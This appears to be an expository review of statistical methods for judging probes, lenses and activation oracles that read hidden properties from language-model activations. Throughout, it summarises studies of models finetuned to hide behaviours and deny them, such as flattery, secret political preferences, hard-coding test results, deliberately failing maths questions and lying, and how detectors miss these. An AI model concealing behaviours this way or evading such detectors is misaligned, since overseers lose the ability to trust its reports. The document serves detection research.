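| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.794 (0.763–0.826) | 0.821 (0.790–0.851) | 0.562 (0.525–0.598) |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 (0.833–0.866) | 0.777 (0.757–0.797) | 0.716 (0.694–0.738) |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512 (0.470–0.553) | 0.657 (0.615–0.699) | 0.702 (0.661–0.743) |
| Triggers | 0.527 (0.465–0.590) | 0.516 (0.454–0.578) | 0.517 (0.456–0.579) |
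| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The medians don't show how much the results varied between benchmarks. The linear probe's median of 0.661 is the midpoint between 0.527 and 0.794, and no benchmark has a score near it. The probe worked fairly well on two benchmarks and was near chance on the other two. The oracle was much better than the probe on EvalAwareBench and much worse on WildChat. On Triggers, all three families were near chance.

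The BBH scores are weak evidence that any method detected recognition of a test, because on BBH the opening word ("Answer" or "Make") predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A method could score well by detecting the type of task instead.

The researchers also chose the best readouts by their median AUC on these same benchmarks. With 11 positions, they had 110 combinations of probe and position to choose from, 242 for the lens and 198 for the oracle. This problem doesn't affect the probes' layers, which they chose on labelled reasoning from the base model. As a check, they applied the same layer selection to 12 neutral directions. At the position where the best probe had a median of 0.661, the 95th percentile of the neutral directions had a median of 0.692. That comparison is somewhat harsh on the probe, since a different neutral direction may have done well on each benchmark, but it gives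 little reason to trust the probe's median.

The lens results depended heavily on the choice of words. A readout based on "fictional" and "simulation", following Anthropic's earlier work, had a median of 0.531, which alone would have suggested that the lens detected almost nothing. The score of 0.717 came from a long list of words such as "exam" and "benchmark", minus a list that included "customer" and "production".

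The labels used to train the six probes may explain part of the difficulty. Over 3,176 prompts from 16 benchmarks, the organism added the marker to 45.6% of those on which the base model had mentioned being tested, and to 17.2% of the others. The base model's remarks would have an AUC of only about 0.62 as a yes-or-no predictor of the marker. A probe could therefore predict those remarks perfectly and still detect the marker poorly.

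The marker may also be partly random. Donnelly and colleagues labelled each prompt from a single answer because the marker rate hardly changed when they sampled eight answers per prompt. But the rate can stay stable even if different prompts get the marker each time. For 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the average rate was 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between samples. That is not much below the 2.3 points expected if every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of getting the marker. On BBH, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, far below the 3.4 expected from chance alone, so the labels there seem much more repeatable. Random labels would limit the AUC of every method, including a probe trained on the marker.

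Borrowed directions can affect a behaviour without predicting when it occurs. Adding the direction from the 16 prompt pairs to the organism's activations raised the marker rate on Triggers from 4.8% to 45.7%. Used as a probe on the same benchmark, that direction had an AUC of 0.443. This low score shows that the direction failed to separate the prompts that got the marker from those that did not, but it does not show that the direction is unrelated to the marker.

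### Whether a new family adds anything

Comparing families by their best test scores favours whichever family had the most versions. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow. For every task:

1. Fit all the existing methods and choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
2. Record that method's AUC on the test data.
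3. Add the new family to the set and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The result is the gain from having the new family available to someone who doesn't know the test scores. It can be negative because a method may do well on the validation data by luck.

They ran this test on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including news headlines, grammar and athletes' sports. The existing methods were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help when training data was scarce or one class was rare. In those conditions the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets, but there was still no average gain.

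When some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts, validation scores were no longer reliable. In direct comparisons under those conditions, logistic regression did better on average than the one autoencoder probe tested.

Another experiment shows how a weak comparison can make a family of probes look useful. Autoencoder probes on the last token beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use every token and the other methods still used only the last. It fell by more than half, to 8.7%, when the other methods included an attention probe, which can also read every token. The experiment used at most 60 datasets, and these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

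Sparse autoencoders had one success, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, a single autoencoder feature agreed with the majority vote more often than a logistic probe trained on the original labels did. A probe with one feature has little capacity to fit labeling errors in its training data.

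These experiments used existing models rather than models finetuned for the study, so they do not show how well autoencoders detect newly learned facts. The procedure would still suit the customer records well. The company could use the validation customers to choose a method for each field, once with activation oracles among the candidates and once without, and then compare the results on the test customers.

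### Comparisons on finetuned models

Karvonen and colleagues compared different kinds of method on models finetuned to keep secrets. On the 20 models with a secret word, their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, a method based on the logit lens. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of three tasks, the oracle also matched or beat the best method without access to the internals, which had the model continue a user's message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

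The choice of tokens can matter as much as the family of probe. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions named the secret word 4.4% of the time when it read every token of the prompt, and 21.6% of the time when it read only the token that opens the model's reply. That difference is as large as the gap between the oracle and the logit lens, so some of the measured difference between families may come from the choice of tokens.

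The same study also used the persona models, which had learned six attributes for each of 100 invented people. Given activations from a prompt containing only the persona's name, the oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The researchers could not train a linear probe for comparison because often only three to five personas shared a value of an attribute. The customer records would allow that comparison because they include at least 20 test customers for every value of the yes-or-no and multi-valued fields.

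Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in *AuditBench*. They finetuned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many fragments of text for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0% without using activations.

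The usefulness of reading activations depended on how the researchers trained the model. They taught the behaviours through either documents describing them or example conversations. With the milder training against confessing, tools that used the model's internals raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. With the stronger training, these tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles were among the best of the tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

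These figures measure both what each tool revealed and how well the agent used it. For example, when the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

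The ranking also changed between behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle all read activations from the same 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts appeared to come from an Anthropic researcher, the behaviour may never have affected the activations.

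## What a near-chance result shows

Suppose the loan probe has an AUC of 0.52 on the 200 test customers. The model may not have learned who has a loan, but there are at least six other possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative probe result as weak evidence of absence, because the result shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen point in the model.

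| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The model did not learn the field | Ask the finetuned model about it, both directly and through tasks that depend on it |
| The model learned the field, but these prompts do not bring it up | Use prompts that make the field relevant, and read other tokens |
| The activations contain the field in a form this probe cannot read | Try other layers and another probe family |
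| The probe learned to detect something else | Train a probe on the field's own labels, or hold the suspected cue constant |
| The labels are wrong | Check a sample by hand and compare the records with the model's answers |
| The threshold is in the wrong place | Compute AUC, which needs no threshold |
| The sample is too small | Calculate the smallest score the test could reliably detect |

### Checking each explanation

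The threshold is the quickest thing to check. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The paper's threshold flags 1% of ordinary answers. At the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe ranked these lies well but flagged none of them, so its balanced accuracy was at most 0.5. The layer also mattered. At layer 20, a probe trained the same way had an AUC of 0.12. That is far from chance, but averaging it with good scores from other layers could easily give a figure near 0.5.

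To find out whether the finetuned model learned the field, the company can ask it which customers have a loan. If it usually answers correctly and the base model does not, the finetuned model has learned the field and the probe failed to detect it. Wrong answers are less informative, because a model may have learned the information and also learned to deny having it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also used indirect tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the correct word endings depend on the user's gender. The comparison with the base model is necessary because a model may claim to have behaviours it was never trained to have. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did so in response to 17.5% to 20% of the questions about four hidden behaviours.

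A model may also have learned something that only some prompts activate. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that promotes a fictional cloud provider. When asked about computer chips, it promoted the provider in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free-tier customers. A one-line difference between the system prompts caused the gap in the probe's scores described earlier. With another model they tested, which hides its maths ability, AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the prompt included an example of the behaviour.

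The choice of token can have a similar effect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports probes trained and tested on lies that a model told without being instructed to. Accuracy was 54% to 58% at the last token of the prompt and 91% to 93% in the response. Perhaps it was not yet settled at the end of the prompt whether the model would lie. For the loan field, the company could also replace the reminders about phone calls with requests to assess a customer's finances.

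Some behaviours may have no internal signal that is common to all their instances. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give the example of a chess program that often makes a certain type of attack without representing it anywhere, because each move results from a separate search (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025). A missing signal is less likely for the loan field, because a model that can output whether a customer has a loan must compute the answer before writing it. The last token before the answer is therefore a good place to look.

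Borrowed probes are especially likely to detect something other than the intended property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested existing lie probes on a model whose system prompt told it to play a character with false beliefs. Most had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers then placed the honest answers and the lies after the same system prompt, so the probes could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart. Several probes fell below chance, but two barely changed and a newly trained one stayed above 0.90. The activations still contained the signal, and the probes that failed had apparently relied on something else.

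Al Zami and colleagues found a similar problem with directions based on role-play, which compare a model's activations when it plays deceptive and honest characters. Of the 139 lies told by the Llama model, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only whether a reply was a denial gave an AUC of 0.916. When the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest denials, all worded "I do not know the answer," the role-play directions did no better than random directions. A different direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

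Wrong labels pull AUC towards 0.5. If a share a of the labelled positives are really negatives, a share b of the labelled negatives are really positives, and the errors are unrelated to the scores, then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With 20% of the labels wrong in each class, a true AUC of 0.70 becomes 0.62.

### The smallest signal a test can detect

Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%, which means that the test would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest AUC detectable with that power is about

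0.5 + (1.645 + 0.842) × the standard deviation at chance

A significant result has to be 1.645 standard deviations above chance, and the other 0.842 ensures that 80% of results get that far. The standard deviation for the loan field is 0.041, so the smallest detectable AUC is 0.60. The same reasoning gives these limits for the 200 test customers:

| Field | Metric | Chance level | Detectable with 80% power |
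|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, loan | AUC | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Premium | AUC | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Country | Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Occupation | Accuracy | 0.125 | 0.19 |
| Year of birth | Rank correlation | 0 | 0.18 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many customers. Detecting an AUC of 0.55 therefore takes about 410 customers per class. With only 100 per class, the test would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

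The test for the premium field has less power because only 20 of the test customers are subscribers. Adding non-subscribers hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only lower the detectable AUC from 0.67 to 0.66. To detect an AUC of 0.60, the company needs nearly 60 subscribers, or nearly 600 customers if one in ten subscribes. A Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, here six fields, reduces power further and raises the detectable AUC to 0.63 for the loan field and 0.72 for the premium field.

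A gain over the base model can be harder to detect than a difference from a fixed chance level, because the base model's score is also uncertain. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives a formula for comparing two AUCs. If the AUCs are 0.50 and 0.60 and their errors are unrelated, about 204 customers per class are needed, twice as many as for comparing 0.60 with a fixed value of 0.5. Fewer are needed if the two probes tend to make the same errors.

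These calculations concern the probe that the company actually fitted, which may be poor if it had too few training customers. Take a difference-of-means probe on activations of k numbers, with n training customers per class and noise equal in all directions. If the groups' averages are d standard deviations apart, the angle θ between the probe and the right direction is given roughly by

cos θ = d / √(d² + 2k/n)

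Suppose the right direction has an AUC of 0.90. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a probe trained on 200 customers per class would have an AUC of only about 0.64, and one trained on 2,000 per class would have about 0.80. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the loss may be smaller in practice. The company can train the probe on a quarter, half and all of its customers. If AUC is still rising at the end, the training set is too small.

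### "Not significant" and "shown to be small"

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent or even small. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small groups of people whose heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28). If differences of up to three beats per minute are negligible, these data cannot rule out a larger one. The result is inconclusive, although many articles would report it as "no difference".

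An equivalence test can show that an effect is small. The researcher first chooses bounds within which any effect would be negligible. The standard procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests. One is used to reject effects above the upper bound, and the other is used to reject effects below the lower bound. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies within the bounds. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval is entirely inside the bounds.

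The table shows the possible outcomes for a yes-or-no field when an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 counts as negligible:

| Customers per class | AUC | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 | Above chance, and too large to be negligible |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.45–0.59 | Inconclusive |
| 570 | 0.51 | 0.48–0.54 | Not significant, and shown to be small |
| 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | Above chance, but shown to be small |

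If the true AUC is 0.5, showing that it is within 0.05 of chance with 80% power takes about 570 customers per class. This is impossible with 100 per class, because the 90% interval is about 0.13 wide and the bounds are only 0.10 apart. With 80% power, the loan test can show that AUC is within 0.12 of chance, but no closer. For the premium test, the limit is 0.20, so the company could at best say that AUC is probably between 0.30 and 0.70.

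Simulations of a memory experiment in *Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025) give similar results. In the experiment, 100 people each judge two words they have studied and two they have not, which gives 200 items per class. The power to detect an AUC of 0.60 is 0.95. The power to show that AUC is within 0.10 of chance is 0.93 if the true value is 0.50, but 0.80 if it is 0.53. The simulation appears to treat each person's answers as independent of each other, an assumption the company could not make about its five prompts per customer.

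The bounds have to be set before anyone sees the score, and they depend on the purpose. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that an AUC of 0.60 may be worthwhile for an interview technique that costs almost nothing, whereas one that needs expensive training might have to reach 0.80. Tomek and colleagues describe another approach, using the example of a drug that weakens muscles. If acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to explain the weakness, a study can set its bounds at ±0.1. Similarly, if the same kind of probe has an AUC of 0.80, or 0.30 above chance, on a field that the model certainly learned, the company could count anything within 0.10 of chance as negligible. Using those bounds would take about 143 customers per class.

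A successful equivalence test rules out a small test sample as the explanation for a near-chance score. It shows only that this probe scores close to chance on these prompts and labels, so the model may still have learned the property.

### Positive controls

A positive control applies the same procedure to a case where the signal is known to exist. If the procedure fails there, a near-chance score elsewhere is little evidence that the signal is absent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used two such controls when it tested whether language models can report changes that researchers make to their activations. The first was a linear probe, which detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%, so the signal was present. The second was a model finetuned to report such changes, which showed that the scoring procedure could recognise a success.

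The company could use three kinds of positive control. The first is a planted signal. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a method for finding patterns in DNA sequences, simulates labels from five real features and checks whether the method recovers them. A null result is informative only if the method can recover a planted effect of similar size. For the customer records, the company would choose a direction in the real activations and generate artificial yes-or-no labels from it, with enough randomness that the best possible AUC is 0.70. It would then train and test a new probe, and repeat the process many times. The share of significant results estimates the power of the whole procedure, including any loss from a small training set. This control does not test whether the prompts bring up the loan.

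The second control is a field that the model is known to have learned. If the model can state nearly every customer's occupation when asked, a probe should detect occupation from the same activations used to test for the loan. If the probe can't, the prompts, tokens or layers are probably unsuitable, and a near-chance score for the loan is uninformative. If it can, the setup is more likely to be suitable for the loan too, but this is not certain, because a request to write to a customer may bring up occupation more readily than a loan.

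The third option is to test a prompted version of the same property. The company gives the base model a system prompt stating which customers have loans, then runs the usual prompts and trains a probe as before. This test is usually easier than the finetuned version because the information is in the text. A probe that fails it is unlikely to detect a loan that the model learned about in finetuning, but a probe that passes may still miss one, since finetuning may not produce the same signal.

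Positive controls can fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes one that removes a direction from a model's activations to make the model worse at predicting a particular word. The test should then detect that the direction matters. Detection rates ranged from 7% to 100% across four combinations of model and layer. At the layer where the rate was 7%, in 93% of cases removing the direction harmed predictions of the chosen word less than it harmed other predictions. The control had not produced the intended effect, so the low detection rate was not evidence that the test was insensitive. The researchers used the control only at the two layers where it usually worked as intended.

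### Lie detectors on models with checked beliefs

In a June 2026 study of these problems, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute counted a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. If a finetuned model does not hold the belief it is supposed to be hiding, its denial is honest and a detector is right not to flag it. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence of the intended beliefs in most of them.

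They therefore trained 13 new organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours, such as assuming the user is a woman, inventing citations, or deliberately getting maths questions wrong in English. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the base model's responses, had another model lightly edit them, and finetuned on the edited responses without the system prompt. The organisms mention the hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies.

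To check for each belief, the researchers discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. This reasoning might not reflect what the organisms actually compute, because they had learned from examples of such reasoning, so the researchers also tested some of them on unfamiliar tasks. Organisms with a belief about the user's gender applied it in 60% of cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

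Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is their version of the lie detector from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- Did-You-Lie is a probe on the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions detector uses no activations. It classifies the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the lie.
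- The reasoning judge is another language model that reads the written reasoning and the reply.

They trained the first three separately for each organism. The table compares median scores on ordinary prompted lies, in which a system prompt leads the model to give false answers to trivia questions, with scores on the organisms:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, organisms |
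|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's balanced accuracy was near chance and Did-You-Lie's was not, but their median AUCs were equal. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Did-You-Lie came close to that, so most of Apollo's shortfall was probably due to its strict threshold.

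The size of the drop is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper describes the scores on prompted lies as coming from the organisms' base models, but its appendix gives different scores for those two models. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on one and 0.88 on the other, so its drop to 0.65 may be larger than the table shows. The unrelated questions had 0.76 and 0.80 on the base models, which would make their drop smaller.

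To test whether finetuning caused the drop, the researchers gave one of the base models the system prompts for the two gender behaviours and ran the detectors again. Apollo and the unrelated questions still had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.70. They fail on this kind of lie even without finetuning, so their poor results on the gender organisms are not evidence that finetuning hides lies. Did-You-Lie reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, so its drop on the organisms appears to come from finetuning.

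That still leaves several possibilities. The finetuned model may hold the belief less firmly, or its activations may differ when it denies something it learned in finetuning. An outdated probe is a less likely explanation, because the researchers retrained Did-You-Lie for each organism. The prompted version was also an easy control for this probe, because its system prompt tells the model to deny what it knows, much like the prompts in the probe's training data. The control covered only the gender behaviours. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues later detected most of these organisms' lies much better with stronger probes.

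Doubtful labels weaken positive results as well as negative ones. Smith and colleagues note that finetuning a model on documents that state a false claim sometimes makes the model believe it and sometimes doesn't. A detector that doesn't flag the model's denials may therefore be correct, and one that does may have detected only a learned response to certain questions. Cooney and colleagues audited an existing dataset of lies about hazardous questions. A language model disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If 34% of the lies were really honest answers and the other labels were right, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only 0.83. The true effect is unclear, because a model can contradict its own belief even when the answer key is wrong.

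Labels that depend on the wording of a text can create a false signal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's written conclusion is correct. With labels based on matching keywords, the probes had an AUC of 0.856, but a classifier using ten simple features of the answer, such as its length, reached 0.870. When two language models judged the conclusions more carefully, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the simple features beat the smaller model's probes by about 0.13 AUC.

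The reasoning judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors. Part of this lead comes from the study's design, because the judge reads the model's reasoning and the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Smith and colleagues had already warned that labels taken from written reasoning cannot show whether a detector would catch deception the model does not write down. On prompted lies, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.95 and 0.97 for the two Qwen base models, but only 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which writes no separate reasoning before it answers.

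## How to weigh a near-chance result against a stronger one

Suppose a logistic probe has an AUC of 0.52 on the loan field, and a small neural network that reads the same activations has an AUC of 0.70. Their average, 0.61, describes neither probe. Adding a third probe with an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, would lower the average to 0.57 even though the activations hadn't changed. It makes more sense to treat each score as separate evidence about the activations, and here the neural network's score is much stronger evidence than the logistic probe's.

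### A probe's score as a lower bound

A probe computes its score from the activation, and no computation can add information about the label. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists this rule, the data-processing inequality, among the basic results of information theory. For a label Y, an activation H and a probe f,

I(Y; f(H)) ≤ I(Y; H)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

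AUC has a similar limit. The best possible reader ranks customers by how much more probable their activations are among borrowers than among non-borrowers. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score catches more borrowers at any false-positive rate, so none has a higher AUC. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) gives the exact limit for a simple case. If the two classes have normally distributed activations that differ only in their means, by s standard deviations, no classifier can have an AUC above Φ(s/√2).

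A fitted probe's true AUC, meaning its AUC on an unlimited number of new customers, is therefore a lower bound on the AUC of the best possible probe of the same activations. If the neural network's true AUC is 0.70, the best possible probe's is at least 0.70, even though the logistic probe's AUC is 0.52. Because 0.70 is an estimate from 200 test customers, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 0.63, is a safer bound.

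Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give a bound in bits:

I(Y; H) ≥ uncertainty about the label without the activation − the probe's log loss

The loan field has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the neural network has a log loss of 0.63 nats (0.91 bits), the activations contain at least 0.09 bits of information about the loan. A log loss of 0.72 nats (1.04 bits) for the logistic probe would give a lower bound of −0.04 bits, which is true but useless because mutual information can't be negative.

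Some low scores in Pimentel and colleagues' own results cannot reflect what the activations contain. They compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vector for a word also depends on the sentence, but in principle one can work out the word from it, so it must hold at least as much information about the word's part of speech as fastText's vector does. For each representation, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT also did worse in five of the other ten languages, though by almost nothing in one of them. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a limited training set.

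They conclude that researchers should always prefer the probe with the best score, however complex it is. But they point out that a perfect probe could recover everything about a sentence from its activations, so a high score may reflect only what was in the text. This problem is serious for grammar and the sex field, but less so for the loan field if the company assigned loans at random, because any true AUC above 0.5 on new customers must then come from finetuning.

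For sex, the relevant quantity is the finetuned model's gain over the base model. Each model's score is a lower bound, but the gain is not one, because the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. If the finetuned model's probe is poor, the true difference could be large even when the measured gain is 0.02.

The logistic probe's near-chance score is still evidence about how easy the loan is to read, which Voita and Titov also measure with description length. If the probe had enough training data, its score suggests that the model does not represent the loan along a single direction.

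### Several near-chance results

Near-chance results give no upper bound, however many families agree. All of them may fail for the same reason, such as prompts that rarely bring up the loan. Hai and Li analysed this case for probes that detect demographic information when only a share α of the texts contain any. In their model, the best possible AUC is

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

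When s is very large, this becomes 1 − (1 − α)²/2. If the prompts bring up the loan for only 10% of customers, even a perfect reader has an AUC of about 0.595, slightly below the 0.60 that the loan test can reliably detect. The limit applies to both linear probes and neural networks, so trying more probe families would not help. Hai and Li recommend describing such a result as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

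### What the stronger result has to survive

The bound depends on the stronger score being sound. If the neural network's AUC of 0.70 came from a leak between the training and test customers, there is no bound. If the network detected the length of customers' names, the bound holds but isn't evidence of what the model learned. The high score therefore has to hold up in comparisons with the base model, the text and simple cues before anyone uses it to dismiss a low one.

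Choosing the best family inflates the score just as choosing the best layer does. With six independent families that cannot detect the loan, the highest AUC averages about 0.55 and exceeds 0.60 one time in 20, so an AUC of 0.58 from the best of six is weak evidence. The max-statistic test corrects for this if you record the highest AUC across all the families for each shuffle.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested eight probes on distinguishing two types of failure in language models, and only one had a confidence interval that excluded the chance level of 0.5. The paper treats that one as a chance result. With eight independent 95% intervals, at least one would exclude 0.5 by chance about a third of the time. Probes that predicted whether a model would fail at all performed significantly better than chance in every setting. But the average failure rate of five other models on the same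 item was a better predictor, so those probes may have detected little more than the item's difficulty.

### Families that read different inputs

A lower bound applies only to the input that produced it. If an attention probe over all tokens has an AUC of 0.75, the activations of the whole prompt contain information about the loan. The last token's activation may still contain none, so a near-chance result there does not conflict with the attention probe's result. But if the last token's activation is enough for an AUC of 0.75, so is any input that includes it.

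If a prompt asks the model about the field and the log-probabilities of its yes/no answers rank borrowers with an AUC of 0.72, some probe on the activation just before the answer could do at least as well. This lower bound on probe performance applies only to that prompt.

A probe can also outperform the model's own answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a model that answered yes in all 1,703 trials of one test, so its answers contained no information. A probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.96 in a smaller set of trials and 0.97 in the full set, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that measured word overlap. The paper distinguishes two causes. If the difference between the "yes" and "no" log-probabilities still ranks the cases correctly, the model's threshold is wrong, and moving it solves the problem. If that difference has an AUC near 0.5, the activations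 contain the answer but the model's output does not reflect it.

### Readers that supply the answer themselves

An activation oracle may reconstruct the text and guess the answer from it, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls "text inversion". The oracle's score is then still a valid lower bound, but on what someone could guess from the text.

Li and colleagues tested for this by training a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then asking a language model the same questions about the reconstruction. If this approach does as well as the original method, the original method's score is not evidence of anything beyond the text. The company could also give its oracle the base model's activations for the same customers. If the oracle reports loans there too, its answers are guesses or the records have leaked.

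A near-chance result can come from the limits of the probe, as *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows. A language model chose between two routes through a small graph, and a probe tried to identify a state on the route it had not chosen. Sion fixed the method in advance and tested it once, on 293 pairs of graphs. The probe was right about both graphs in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used the text and the model's choice. Later checks showed that this near-chance result was weak evidence about the model. The probe compared activations with a fixed vector for each possible answer, and those vectors could not reliably identify even some labels printed in the prompt.

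An exploratory follow-up had the opposite problem. A decoder could identify the state on the chosen route and work out the other by elimination, without any information about the unchosen route. A high score would therefore have been misleading, no matter how many families agreed on it. To rule this out, Sion built pairs in which the choice and the vectors for the possible answers stayed identical while the correct answer changed. A decoder that uses only the choice and those vectors must give the same answer for both members of a pair, so it cannot exceed 50%. Accuracy on these pairs was 52.1% (p = 0.18), although the positive controls had worked.

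Expressive readers can also produce false near-chance results. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the base model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. A linear probe could still recover the word from the failing oracle's own activations, and removing the oracle's training updates from some of its middle layers made the word more probable in its answers. The oracle had received the information but learned not to report it, perhaps because the word was present in every training example and never helped distinguish between answers. For the customer records, an oracle trained on the base model is the safer choice.

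### Testing whether two families differ

A significant result for one probe family and a non-significant one for another do not show that the families differ. Suppose a logistic probe has an AUC of 0.59 on the 200 test customers and a difference-of-means probe has 0.55. The one-sided p-values against chance are 0.014 and 0.11. The AUCs differ by 0.04, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of that difference is about 0.041, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard error would be 0.018 and the same difference would be significant.

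A paired bootstrap, like the one for gains over the base model, accounts for this correlation because it computes both families' AUCs from the same resampled customers. The families differ significantly if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The company must choose each family's layer and settings without using the test customers, or the family with more versions will have an advantage.

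This test only shows whether one family is better than another. If the logistic probe's result is significant but the difference between families is not, the company has still detected the loan but can't claim that the logistic probe is the better detector.

### Combining p-values from several families

Instead of comparing families, the company may want a single test of whether any of them detects the loan. Fisher's method is again unsuitable, because all the families use the same test customers. For example, it combines p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 from two probes into 0.017, which is much too small if the probes give nearly identical scores.

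The solution is to combine the scores in one permutation test. Each time the company shuffles the labels, it computes every family's z-score on those labels and uses the sum as the test statistic. Because the families share each shuffle, the test accounts for the correlation between them. For the two probes above, the combined p-value would be about 0.010 if their z-scores were uncorrelated and 0.045 if their correlation were 0.9.

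The sum works well when every family might detect a weak signal, but a family that detects nothing dilutes it. Suppose two families have AUCs of 0.60 and 0.52, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. The sum gives a p-value of about 0.045. The maximum, which uses only the better result and doubles its p-value, gives 0.015. The maximum is the better choice when families are likely to fail in different ways. The company has to choose between the two methods before seeing the scores.

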